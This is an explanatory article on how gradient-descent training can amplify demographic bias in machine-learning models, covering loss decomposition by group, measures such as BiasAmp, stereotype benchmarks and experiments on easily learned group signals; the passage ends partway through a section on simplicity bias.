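# Bias amplification during training: why gradient descent can strengthen demographic bias as the loss falls, and what counters it

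## What it means for training to amplify a bias

Bias amplification is the tendency of some machine-learning models to show a larger difference between groups of people than the data they learned from. A group is any set of examples that share a demographic attribute, such as the gender of the person in a photograph, though experimenters often substitute an artificial attribute that they can control. Most large datasets have some dataset bias, meaning that one group supplies far more examples than another or occurs far more often with some outcome. It is unsurprising that a model learns this bias, but puzzling that it can end up with more of it than the data had, because training consists of fitting the model to those data.

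Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave the first demonstration for models that predict several linked labels at once. They worked with imSitu, a collection of photographs whose labels record an activity and who is performing it. In the training labels for cooking, the cook was a man in 33% of images and a woman in the rest. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on these labels and ran it on new images, which they assumed to have the same make-up. It predicted a male cook in 16% of them. (The paper's abstract gives the same result as a rise from 33% to 68%. Those figures are the gap between women's share and men's, and it is a coincidence that 33% turns up twice.)

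Cooking was one of the worse cases, and the typical effect was modest. Across the 212 activities in the study, amplification averaged 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. The effect was concentrated where the labels were already lopsided, averaging 7.2 points for activities whose labels favoured one gender by at least 70%. "Tuning", for example, was 88% male in the labels and entirely male in the predictions. In a second dataset, which covered 66 kinds of object instead of activities, amplification averaged 3.6 points.

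A model can become more biased than its training data because exaggerating a bias can make its guesses more accurate. Suppose a photograph shows someone cooking but leaves the person's gender unclear, and about 67% of such photographs are labelled "woman". Guessing "woman" every time is right about 67% of the time, while guessing in proportion to the labels is right only about 56% of the time. A model trained for accuracy will therefore drift towards always guessing "woman".

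### Loss, gradient descent and checkpoints

That pressure comes from the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each training example, a formula scores how far the model's output is from the correct answer, and the loss is the average of these scores over all the training examples. For a yes-or-no question, the score is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of one half gives a score of log 2, or about 0.69. A confident right answer scores close to zero, and a confident wrong one scores much higher.

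Gradient descent reduces it by small steps. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, write the standard update as

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t \nabla L(W_t)$$

where $W_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is expensive, so in practice most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it at each step from a small batch of examples. One pass through the full dataset is an epoch.

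A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during training. Researchers can run the same bias test on each checkpoint and plot the results beside the loss. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 780 checkpoints of openly released language models, including 92 from a single model, OLMo 2 1B. Zhao and colleagues' figures describe a finished model, while a series of checkpoints can also show when the bias appeared.

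### How the average can fall while a group loses

The formula for the loss makes no mention of groups, but one can sort its terms by group without changing the total. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, do so for software that marks school science answers, where the groups are English learners and other students. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ examples, and $L_g$ is the average loss within that group, then

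$$L = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g$$

The average loss is thus a sum of group losses, each weighted by the group's share of the examples. The gradient splits in the same way, so a group's influence on each update is also proportional to its share.

Suppose a majority group has 95% of the examples and a minority group has 5%, and both start at a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the majority's loss to 0.30 but raises the minority's to 1.20. The average loss is now 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 1.20, or about 0.35. That is half its starting value, so anyone watching only the average would call the run a success. A real group's share can be even smaller. In Wang and colleagues' data, high-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of all responses, so the model could get nearly all of them wrong with little effect on the overall loss. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without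 Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this combination of a low average loss and a high loss for a small group "representation disparity".

A model's progress on a small group may stall. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. The network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but not the two rare ones until step 183.

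A group's loss can also rise, because all groups share the same parameters and a step that helps one may hurt another. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) showed that gradient descent is not guaranteed to lower the loss of every class, even when it lowers the total. They call the early deterioration the "minority initial drop", which occurs because the gain on the large class at first outweighs the damage to the small one. In their experiment with 60 examples of one class for every example of the other, the model began by labelling almost everything as the large class. Both experiments grouped examples by label, not by demographic group. The arithmetic of the weighted sum is the same for demographic groups, but how strongly the groups' gradients conflict will differ from case to case.

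Examples can also be sorted into aligned ones, which have the label most common in their group, and conflicting ones, which don't. With two labels and two groups, a dataset can hold equal numbers from each group and still contain few conflicting examples. Fazla and Hashemi study this situation with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most landbirds appear against land. They prove, in a simplified mathematical model of a neural network, that if the background is easy enough to learn and matches the label often enough, then for a period at the start of training the expected loss is below log 2 on aligned examples and above it on conflicting ones. A model that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of log 2, so during this period the network does worse on conflicting examples than a model that has learned nothing.

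The theorem covers only the beginning of training and does not specify how long that period lasts. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model usually fits the majority first and only later begins to capture what is particular to the minority. The paper describes imbalance as "not only preserved but often amplified by training".

### Reflecting a bias and amplifying it

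In imSitu, 33% of cooking images show a male cook. A model that predicts a male cook in 33% of these images reflects the dataset bias, one that predicts 16% amplifies it, and one that predicts 45% dampens it. Ordinary fairness measures use only the model's behaviour, so they cannot distinguish these cases. A measure of amplification subtracts a baseline, usually the bias in the data, from the model's bias.

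A model with zero amplification can still be biased, as Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, because the subtraction leaves only the bias that the model and its training added. If the training data record a favourable decision more often for one group than for another, a model with zero amplification must favour that group at the same rate. For some purposes that is unacceptable, and the right target is then well below zero. Careful training cannot settle whether the data were a fair starting point.

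### Three meanings of amplification

Researchers use the word for three different comparisons, and results about one need not carry over to another.

Zhao and colleagues compared predictions with labels, and called a bias amplified when the predictions were more skewed. Hall and colleagues and Wang and colleagues follow the same idea. In the marking software example, human raters gave high scores to different shares of English learners and other students, and the model amplifies the bias if its own scores widen that gap. That happens when it gives undeserved high scores more often to other students, or withholds deserved ones more often from English learners.

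In other work, amplification means a group gap (a difference between groups in error, accuracy or loss) that is larger than some baseline gap. The labels can't provide this baseline because they have no error rate. One baseline, which Bachoc and colleagues report from earlier theoretical work, is the gap in expected error between models trained separately on each group. If a single model trained on everyone has a larger gap, pooling the groups has amplified it.

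A model can make more errors on one group than on others even when its predictions are not skewed. Suppose 10 of 100 English learners wrote answers that deserve a high score, and the model gives high scores to 10 of the other 90 instead. The share of high scores is 10% in both the labels and the predictions, so comparing the rates shows no amplification. Yet the model has misjudged 20 of the 100 students. If it makes few mistakes on everyone else, the gap in error rates between the groups is large.

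For language models, researchers often compare generated text with the training corpus, the text the model learned from. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted how often female and male words share a sentence with each of 220 occupations in Dolma, the training corpus of the language model OLMo 7B. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had the model continue neutral openings about people in the same occupations and counted again. Women were slightly less common in the generated text than in the corpus, so the model had amplified an existing imbalance.

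Whether a language model has amplified a bias in its training text depends largely on what one counts in that text. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3 for short stories about workers whose gender the request left open. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of fine-tuning as before it. The fine-tuning data contained 7.7% more female-coded words than male-coded ones, which Gadhia and colleagues judge far too small a surplus to explain the shift. However, mentions of the workers' occupations in the same data were mostly male. The shift therefore looks like an exaggeration of the data when compared with the overall word count, but it runs opposite to the mentions of occupations.

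### One training run

In all these cases the dataset stays fixed while the parameters change, and amplification can appear between two checkpoints of the same model. Bias can also grow because the data change between one model and the next. Hashimoto and colleagues analysed a service that users leave when it serves them badly, so the next model trains on fewer of them and serves them worse. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated chains of models that each learn from the previous model's outputs. In one experiment on photographs of faces, the minority group disappeared.

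Most research on bias has examined finished models, not either process. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models develop during training, calls the fairness literature "largely diagnostic" because practitioners measure bias afterwards and try remedies, but cannot work out in advance which change to the data would give the behaviour they want. Practitioners cannot work this out from the loss curve either. Hall and colleagues found that amplification in image classifiers was strongest early in training, declined as accuracy improved, and rose slightly near the end. In OLMo 2 1B, Yahia and colleagues found that the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and then largely levelled off.

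Bias can therefore rise, fall or stay the same while the loss falls. For a given bias measure and baseline, the question is under what conditions the measured bias rises from one checkpoint to a later one while the average loss falls, and whether changing the data, the loss function or the length of training can stop it.

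## Choosing a measure and a baseline

To decide whether a checkpoint amplifies a bias, a researcher needs a measure of the model's behaviour and a baseline to compare it with. Changing either one can change whether the same checkpoint counts as amplifying or dampening the bias.

### The BiasAmp score

For each activity or object, Zhao and colleagues compared the share of men among the images a model gave that label with the share in the training labels. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this measure can get the direction of a bias wrong. In COCO, the photograph collection from which Zhao and colleagues took their 66 kinds of object, men appear in 56% of the images with an oven, so the measure treated ovens as linked to men. But men appear in 71% of all the images, so the dataset links ovens to women. The trained model exaggerated that link, and the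 measure recorded the result as a fall in bias of 0.10.

The older measure also mixes two kinds of error. Men accounted for 70% of keyboard images in the labels and 83% in the predictions. Either the model was detecting too many keyboards near men, or it was mistaking women near keyboards for men. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two errors and found that the increase came from the gender predictions, and that the model detected too few keyboards in images of men.

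Their replacement, BiasAmp, measures each direction separately. The version for a group attribute $A$ that influences a task label $T$ is

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A \to T} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{a,\,t} \left[ y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1 - y_{at})\Delta_{at} \right]$$

$$\Delta_{at} = P(\hat{T}_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1) - P(T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1)$$

- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of groups and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of labels. The fraction in front turns the sum into an average over all combinations of the two.
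- $P(T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1)$ is the share of group $a$ that has label $t$ in the data. The term with the hat is the share of group $a$ to which the model gives that label, so $\Delta_{at}$ is the change from data to predictions.
- $y_{at}$ records the direction of the dataset bias. It is 1 if group $a$ and label $t$ occur together more often than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise. Where it is 0 the formula reverses the sign of $\Delta_{at}$, so a model that makes a rare combination even rarer also adds to the score.

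With two groups and one yes-or-no label, the formula reduces to something simpler. If $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the groups' rates of positive labels, with $p_a$ the higher, and $\hat{p}_a$ and $\hat{p}_b$ are the predicted rates, then

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A \to T} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ (\hat{p}_a - \hat{p}_b) - (p_a - p_b) \right]$$

The score is half the amount by which the model widens the gap in rates. A positive score means the model amplifies the bias, and a negative score means the model reduces it. Hall and colleagues calculate both sets of rates on the same test images, so a difference between the training and test sets cannot affect the comparison.

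The other version, $T \to A$, measures how much the task biases a prediction of the group. The two versions can move in opposite directions. When Wang and Russakovsky hid the people in COCO images behind masks, the $A \to T$ score fell from 0.001 to −0.005, because the model had fewer signs of gender to influence its object labels. The $T \to A$ score rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model had to guess gender from the surrounding objects. The older measure nearly doubled, which would have suggested that hiding the people worsened bias amplification overall. A model that never predicts anyone's group has no $T \to A$ amplification, so its BiasAmp score is the $A \to T$ version.

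### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 70% of people in A and 30% of people in B have a positive label. The table compares four models that training might produce. The last column uses the same formula but replaces each group's rate of positive decisions with its average predicted probability.

| What the model knows | Loss | Accuracy | Positive decisions (A, B) | BiasAmp score | Score from probabilities |
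|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: outputs 0.5 and guesses | 0.693 | 50% | 50%, 50% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Only the group: outputs 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B | 0.611 | 70% | 100%, 0% | +0.30 | 0 |
| The answer for half of each group, only the group for the rest | 0.305 | 85% | 85%, 15% | +0.15 | 0 |
| The answer for everyone | near 0 | 100% | 70%, 30% | 0 | 0 |

In the data, the gap between the groups is 40 points. The score is half the difference between the model's gap and this one, so random guessing, which has no gap, scores −0.20. The model that uses only group membership gives everyone in A a probability of 0.7. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, everyone in A gets a positive decision and nobody in B does, so the gap grows to 100 points and the score is 0.30. As the model learns to recognise the right answer, it relies less on the group and the gap shrinks back to 40 points.

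The loss falls at every step, while the measured bias first rises and then falls. A real training run does not necessarily pass through these models in this order, but it tends to when the group is easier to recognise than the task.

The score starts at −0.20 here, as it would for any model that gives both groups the same rate of positive decisions. As the score rises from −0.20 to zero, the model is learning the bias in the data, and amplification begins only above zero. A plot of the score against training time needs a line at zero, because without it the early part of almost any run will look like amplification.

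### From probabilities to decisions

The score is +0.30 even though the model's probabilities are not distorted. If the only thing known about a person is that they belong to group A, the correct probability of a positive label is 0.7, and any other value would give a higher average loss. The cut-off causes the exaggeration by turning every 70% chance into a positive decision. The loss is calculated from the probabilities, not the decisions, so it does not measure this kind of amplification.

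The same effect can account for much of the amplification in a real experiment. Wang and Russakovsky recalculated the older score on the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released for COCO, and got 0.040. The model had predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, but only 71.2% showed one. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off so that these two shares matched, the score fell to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, which constrained the model's predictions across the whole dataset, had reduced it only to 0.021.

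Adjusting the cut-off does not always work. In the example above, half of the decisions are positive, as in the labels, so there is no overall excess to correct. Drawing each decision at random according to the model's probability would instead bring the group-only model's expected score to zero, but it would lower the model's accuracy from 70% to 58%.

A researcher should therefore report amplification scores for both the decisions and the average probabilities. If only the decisions show amplification, the cause is the rule that converts probabilities into decisions, and changing that rule may be enough. If the probabilities show it too, the model overstates the difference between the groups. Decisions can still cause harm when the score for probabilities is zero, since decisions are usually what affects people.

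### Comparing one shared model with separate models

A model can make biased decisions and still be equally accurate for both groups. The group-only model in the example is correct for 70% of group A and 70% of group B, so comparing accuracy would show no difference, even though its mistakes all favour A or disadvantage B.

For gaps in accuracy, Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compare a model trained on both groups with models trained separately on each. Write $\text{acc}_a(M)$ for the test accuracy of model $M$ on group $a$. The expected gap $\tilde{d}$, the observed gap $d$ and the amplification factor $k$ are then

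$$\tilde{d} = \text{acc}_a(M_a) - \text{acc}_b(M_b), \qquad d = \text{acc}_a(M_{ab}) - \text{acc}_b(M_{ab}), \qquad k = \frac{d}{\tilde{d}}$$

If the separate models are right 92% and 84% of the time, the expected gap is 8 points. If the shared model is right 93% and 81% of the time, the observed gap is 12 points, and $k = 12/8 = 1.5$. Part of the observed gap exists because one group is harder for this kind of model, and the ratio measures how much the gap grows when the groups share a model.

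Bell and Sagun keep the groups equal in size, match their labels where they can, and average the accuracy over many training runs with different random starting points. In tasks they built from pairs of image classes, the factor was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much simpler one. The lower factor doesn't make LeNet the fairer choice, because the simpler models in the study had poor accuracy overall and may have had a small gap only because they did badly on every group. Studies that report the factor should therefore also report each group's accuracy.

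The shared model also trains on twice as much data as each separate one, which could affect the gap. Bell and Sagun think this is unlikely to explain their result, because the separate models were more accurate on average despite having less data.

A single ratio can also hide differences between groups. Bell and Sagun trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs of faces, using equal numbers of images for each annotated race. Accuracy was lowest on faces annotated as Black, and the gaps between that group and all but one of the others were larger than training on each group separately would predict. When they compared the other groups with faces annotated as white instead, every gap was smaller than predicted.

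The ratio becomes unstable when the expected gap is close to zero, because a tiny change in that gap then changes the ratio a lot. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) defines the same ratio with test error and uses the absolute size of each gap. This suits the paper's mathematical analysis but discards the sign. Suppose separate training favours group A by 2 points and shared training favours group B by 3. The paper's ratio is 1.5, while Bell and Sagun's is −1.5. Reporting the two gaps avoids this confusion.

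BiasAmp and the ratio suit different data. If half the labels in each group are positive, BiasAmp has no dataset bias to follow. A model that gives positive decisions to 60% of one group and 40% of the other has introduced a bias, but the two changes cancel and the score is zero. According to *DPA* (2024), which proposes another measure, no existing measure could detect both increases and decreases in directional bias on a balanced dataset. Bell and Sagun's ratio works on such data, but it measures accuracy, not how often each group gets a given label.

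### Stereotype preference scores

Text continuation has no correct label for each example, so researchers often test language models with pairs of sentences. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of bias, such as race, age and disability. The sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify a group, as in "women don't know how to drive" and "men don't know how to drive". The stereotype preference score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. Nangia and colleagues treat 50% as ideal.

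A model might prefer one sentence over another only because the name in it is more common. Nangia and colleagues therefore leave the group words in place and score only the words that the two sentences share. They hide one shared word at a time, record the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it, and add up the results. They designed this for models that fill in gaps, and knew of no practical way to do the same for models that predict text from left to right, as most current ones do. The probability of the whole sentence can be used instead, but it includes the probability of the name.

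StereoSet (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) usually keeps the group fixed and varies what the sentence attributes to it. One item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft", "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model ranks the stereotypical option (here "soft") above the anti-stereotypical one ("determined"). A language modelling score measures how often the model ranks a meaningful option above a meaningless one such as "fish".

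The language modelling score matters for early checkpoints. A model that chooses at random gets a stereotype score of 50, the same as an ideal model, so a checkpoint that has learned nothing looks unbiased. Its language modelling score, also 50, distinguishes it from an ideal model. Nadeem and colleagues combine the two by multiplying the language modelling score by $\min(ss, 100 - ss)/50$, where $ss$ is the stereotype score. The combined score can hide a growing bias, though. If the language modelling score rises from 50 to 90 during training and the stereotype score rises from 50 to 60, the combined score improves from 50 to 72, even though the model chooses stereotypes more often.

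### Why a score above 50% is not amplification

A stereotype preference score does not measure a model's bias relative to its training text. If the training text favours the stereotyped version in 70% of pairs and the model prefers it in 60%, the model has reduced the bias even though it scores above 50%.

The score also turns each probability into a decision, as the cut-off did in the worked example. If the training text favoured the stereotyped version by 55 to 45 in every pair, a model that reproduced those proportions exactly would score 100%. The size of each preference is therefore worth reporting too. Nangia and colleagues examined it for three models and found that, in pairs where the models favoured the stereotyped sentence, those with higher scores also tended to favour it more strongly.

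Even when a model does prefer the stereotyped word, the preference may have nothing to do with the group. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, repeated StereoSet's gender items with the genders swapped. If a model prefers "lazy" to "diligent" for women because of a stereotype, it should not have the same preference for men. The language model RoBERTa-Base chose the stereotyped word in 71% of the original items, but also in 64% of the swapped ones. In 39% of the items that would normally count as evidence of bias, the preference was even stronger after the swap. Part of the reason is that the stereotyped words tended to be more common in books.

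Pikuliak and colleagues also changed the attribute in CrowS-Pairs sentences, for example from "weak" to "strong". This should have reversed the model's preference if it were following a stereotype, but the scores before and after the change were strongly correlated. Adding a negation barely affected the average score. For the gender pairs, the statistical uncertainty was too large to distinguish the results from an even split.

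The English data still showed some sign of bias, with preferences consistently a little stronger for the original group than for the control group. The proposed score is this difference. It is a better test of whether the model treats groups differently, but it has no training-data baseline, so it cannot establish amplification.

The quality of the sentences is also disputed. Nangia and colleagues reported that crowdworkers approved 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples they checked, compared with 62% for StereoSet. A later audit that Pikuliak and colleagues cite found only 3% of CrowS-Pairs samples acceptable. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the closely matched pairs as a major strength for measuring a model's preferences in detail, but warns that short, isolated sentences miss biases that depend on context. The scores can serve as one indicator of change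 between checkpoints, as long as researchers use controls and don't treat a score of 50% as a boundary between fair and unfair.

### Comparing generated text with the corpus

The more direct test of amplification compares a language model's output with its training corpus. Thaler and colleagues take the share of generated texts about an occupation that refer to women, subtract women's share in the training corpus, and average the result over occupations. The corpus is a proper baseline, but positive and negative differences can cancel in the average. If women's share falls from 20% in the corpus to 10% in the output for one occupation and rises from 80% to 90% for another, both imbalances have grown, but the differences of −10 and +10 points average to zero. BiasAmp avoids this by reversing the sign where a group is under-represented, and the same correction would work here.

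The two shares should also use the same counting method. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words that shared a sentence with an occupation in the corpus, but in the output they classified whole texts and discarded any that mentioned both genders or neither. This mismatch could account for some of the difference between corpus and output. Applying the same classification to passages of similar length from both would rule this out.

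Bias amplification can also be measured against baselines other than the training corpus. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of the language model BERT fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations, and calculated the $T \to A$ score for the same output against several baselines. The score was +0.137 against an assumed even split between "he" and "she", +0.037 against counts from English Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data, and −0.125 against US employment statistics. Only a comparison with the training text measures what training added. The other baselines measure the distance from equality or from the labour market, which may matter more for a particular use.

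### Zero amplification is not fairness

Wang and Russakovsky cite COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as an example of an unfair model with almost no bias amplification. Its BiasAmp score was close to zero at almost every cut-off for "high risk". Yet at every realistic cut-off, the share of non-reoffenders it rated high risk differed greatly between two racial groups. The labels in such systems usually come from arrest records, which also reflect whom the police chose to arrest.

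Aiming for a score below zero also has drawbacks. In the 70/30 example, equal rates of positive decisions would require a score of −0.20. If the labels are right and both groups receive positive decisions at a rate of 50%, then at least 20 of every 100 people in group A are wrongly refused a positive decision, and at least 20 of every 100 in group B wrongly receive one. Hall and colleagues likewise note that dampening in general may mean turning down qualified members of the advantaged group.

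### Averages, seeds and single benchmarks

Average accuracy is a poor guide to amplification. Bell and Sagun found that the models with high average accuracy consistently widened the gap between easy and hard groups. Accuracy on the training data can be even less informative. In one of their experiments, ResNet-18 eventually reached perfect training accuracy on both groups, but a large gap remained on the test images.

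Results from a single run are also unreliable. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training examples. Two seeds can give equally accurate models with different biases, because both can have the same loss. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of image network five times each to recognise features of faces. The networks' ranking by accuracy was consistent, but their BiasAmp scores varied too much between runs to show which kind was fairer. Of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported results without error bars.

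An overall bias score can vary little between training runs while the scores for individual categories vary widely. Yahia and colleagues compared ten language models that differed only in their random seed. The overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.94 percentage points between them, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. The original benchmark has only 63 pairs in that category, so if a model's preference changes on one pair, the category score moves by 1.6 points.

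Two benchmarks can also give conflicting results for the same change. Yahia and colleagues found that when the developers of one set of models left Reddit posts out of the training data, scores for racial stereotypes moved in opposite directions on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. A researcher's conclusion about the Reddit data would therefore have depended on which benchmark they used. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025), which compares the two benchmarks on gender, finds that they capture stereotypes differently despite their similar design.

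## Checking whether the group is easier to recognise than the task

When a measure shows amplification, one likely cause is that the model can recognise the group more easily than it can do the task. Each input contains a task signal, the part that determines the correct answer, and usually a group signal, the part that reveals the example's group. In biased data, both signals help to predict the label. At each step, gradient descent favours whichever signal lowers the loss faster, so the model can come to rely on a signal that helps immediately more than on a more accurate one that takes longer to learn.

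### A model with two inputs

A model with only two parameters is enough to show this. Suppose the label $y$ and the group $g$ are each +1 or −1, with both values equally common, and that they agree on 70% of examples. The model receives two inputs, $4g$ and $y$. The second is the answer itself, so the task is trivial, but the group input is four times as large. The output is

$$f = 4w_1 g + w_2 y$$

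and its sign is the model's decision. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is the average of $(y - f)^2$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\left[(y - f)\,x\right]$$

where $x$ is the pair of inputs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. At the start $f$ is zero, so the two rates are the averages of $4gy$ and $y^2$. The average of $gy$ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which makes the rates 1.6 and 1. The output then multiplies the group weight by 4 again, so the group's contribution to the output initially grows 6.4 times as fast as the task's. On conflicting examples the two contributions have opposite signs, and the larger one determines the decision.

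| Time | Group's contribution ($4w_1$) | Task's contribution ($w_2$) | Loss on aligned examples | Loss on conflicting examples | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.48 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Until about $t = 0.41$, the model misclassifies every conflicting example. It makes the same decisions as the group-only model in the earlier 70/30 example and has a BiasAmp score of +0.30, even though the average loss has fallen by more than half by then. After that, the task input contributes more than the group input, so every decision is right and the score is zero. The group weight shrinks because the task input leaves less and less for it to explain, and because the errors it causes on conflicting examples bring it back down.

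The group gets ahead only if its input is large enough and agrees with the label often enough. If the group input were the same size as the task input, its contribution would start growing at 0.4 against the task's 1, and the model would classify conflicting examples correctly from the first step. The theorem of Fazla and Hashemi on early losses assumes a condition of the same form,

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

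where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the group and task signals and $\alpha$ is the share of aligned examples. Here the left side is 16 × 0.4 = 6.4 and the right side is 1. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) arrived at the same two requirements from experiments with coloured digits: a bias does harm if it is easier to learn than the target and correlates strongly enough with it.

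The final solution ignores the group only because the task input is free of noise. If the input is instead $y$ plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, the trained model gives the task input a weight of 0.46 and the group a weight of 0.22, because group membership helps to predict $y$ when the task input is noisy. This model gives positive decisions to 74% of one group and 26% of the other, a BiasAmp score of about +0.04. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, prove a related result for linear networks: when examples vary enough within each cluster of similar inputs, the signal shared by the largest clusters keeps a large influence after training has converged. Longer training removes the early advantage of an easily recognised group signal, but the model still uses the group when the task input is uncertain.

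### The same pattern in image classifiers

Hall and colleagues tested this explanation on real networks with an artificial group. They randomly labelled half the classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, as positive and the other half as negative. They then inverted the colours of some images and treated inverted and normal images as the two groups. Inversion adds almost nothing new to the picture and is easy to detect. A network trained to spot it was right on 96% of test images.

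Hall and colleagues set the dataset bias with a parameter $\epsilon$, inverting positive images at a rate of $1/2 - \epsilon$ and negative ones at $1/2 + \epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is zero, inversion is unrelated to the label, and when it is one half, inversion determines the label. For the main experiment they chose $\epsilon = 0.3$, so 20% of positive images and 80% of negative ones were inverted. A model that recognised inversion perfectly and used nothing else would have a BiasAmp score of +0.20 on these data.

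They trained 50 copies of ResNet-110, an image network with 110 layers, for 500 epochs each, cutting the learning rate to a tenth after 250 epochs and again after 375. In these runs, amplification peaked early and later declined, as described earlier, but it also rose slightly after each cut in the learning rate. The paper does not explain these small rises.

Early in training, the networks very quickly became accurate on aligned test images, while their accuracy on conflicting ones started very low and improved much more gradually. The two-input model follows the same pattern, but here the task is hard and the change takes many epochs instead of happening at a single moment.

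If the relative ease of the two signals causes the early peak, swapping their roles should remove it. Hall and colleagues therefore made inversion the label to predict and used the photograph's content to define the group. Early in training, the networks dampened bias because they learned to detect inversion before they learned anything about the group. The dampening largely disappeared later, as they began to use the group signal too.

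*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) had already tried such a swap, using digit and colour as the two attributes. In 99% of the training images, the colour matched the digit. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, a network trained to name the digit was right only 50% of the time, compared with 96% for a network trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour, the same correlation barely reduced accuracy, from 100% to 99.97%. In the digit task, the loss on training images whose colour did not match the digit rose at first, and began to fall only once the loss on matching images was close to zero. In the colour task, the two losses were almost indistinguishable.

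Nam and colleagues inferred which signal was easier from the harm it did, so their experiment cannot independently confirm that ease is the cause. Hall and colleagues varied the ease directly. They blended pairs of photographs from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, so that one photograph determined the label and the other the group:

$$I = \eta I_{\text{group}} + (1 - \eta) I_{\text{class}}$$

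Here $\eta$ is the weight of the group photograph, not the learning rate. When $\eta$ was low, the group was hard to see and the networks dampened the bias. Once $\eta$ passed 0.5, the group photograph was the more visible one, and the BiasAmp score rose steadily, becoming positive at higher values of $\eta$. The dataset bias and the ease of the group signal were separate settings in this experiment, so it is the best evidence that ease affects amplification independently of dataset bias.

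### Model size, weight decay and the amount of data

A model's capacity, roughly how complicated a pattern it can represent, also affects amplification. Hall and colleagues varied their network's depth, width, and weight decay, which limits capacity by shrinking the parameters during training. In all three cases, amplification was lowest at some middle capacity and higher on both sides.

They suggest that a small network cannot extract the task signal well and relies on inversion instead. A large one can extract both signals, and can use the group to become more confident in answers it already favours, which lowers the training loss further. Their measurements of overconfidence, the amount by which a model's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy, only weakly support the explanation for large networks. Overconfidence and amplification rose together among larger models, but amplification fell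 as overconfidence rose among smaller ones.

Test accuracy was highest with a weight decay of $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$, but amplification was lowest with a weight decay nearly three times as strong, $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$. Accuracy kept improving with depth and width across the range tested, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant going past the low point of the V.

The amount of training data had a less regular effect. Amplification was lower with the full training set and with a very small one than with a moderately reduced one. Hall and colleagues suspect that models trained on very few images learn accidental patterns instead of the dataset bias.

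Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a reason why more data can shift a model from the group signal to the task signal. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections that the rule leaves for each example:

$$\text{total} = L(p) + N \times (\text{average correction per example})$$

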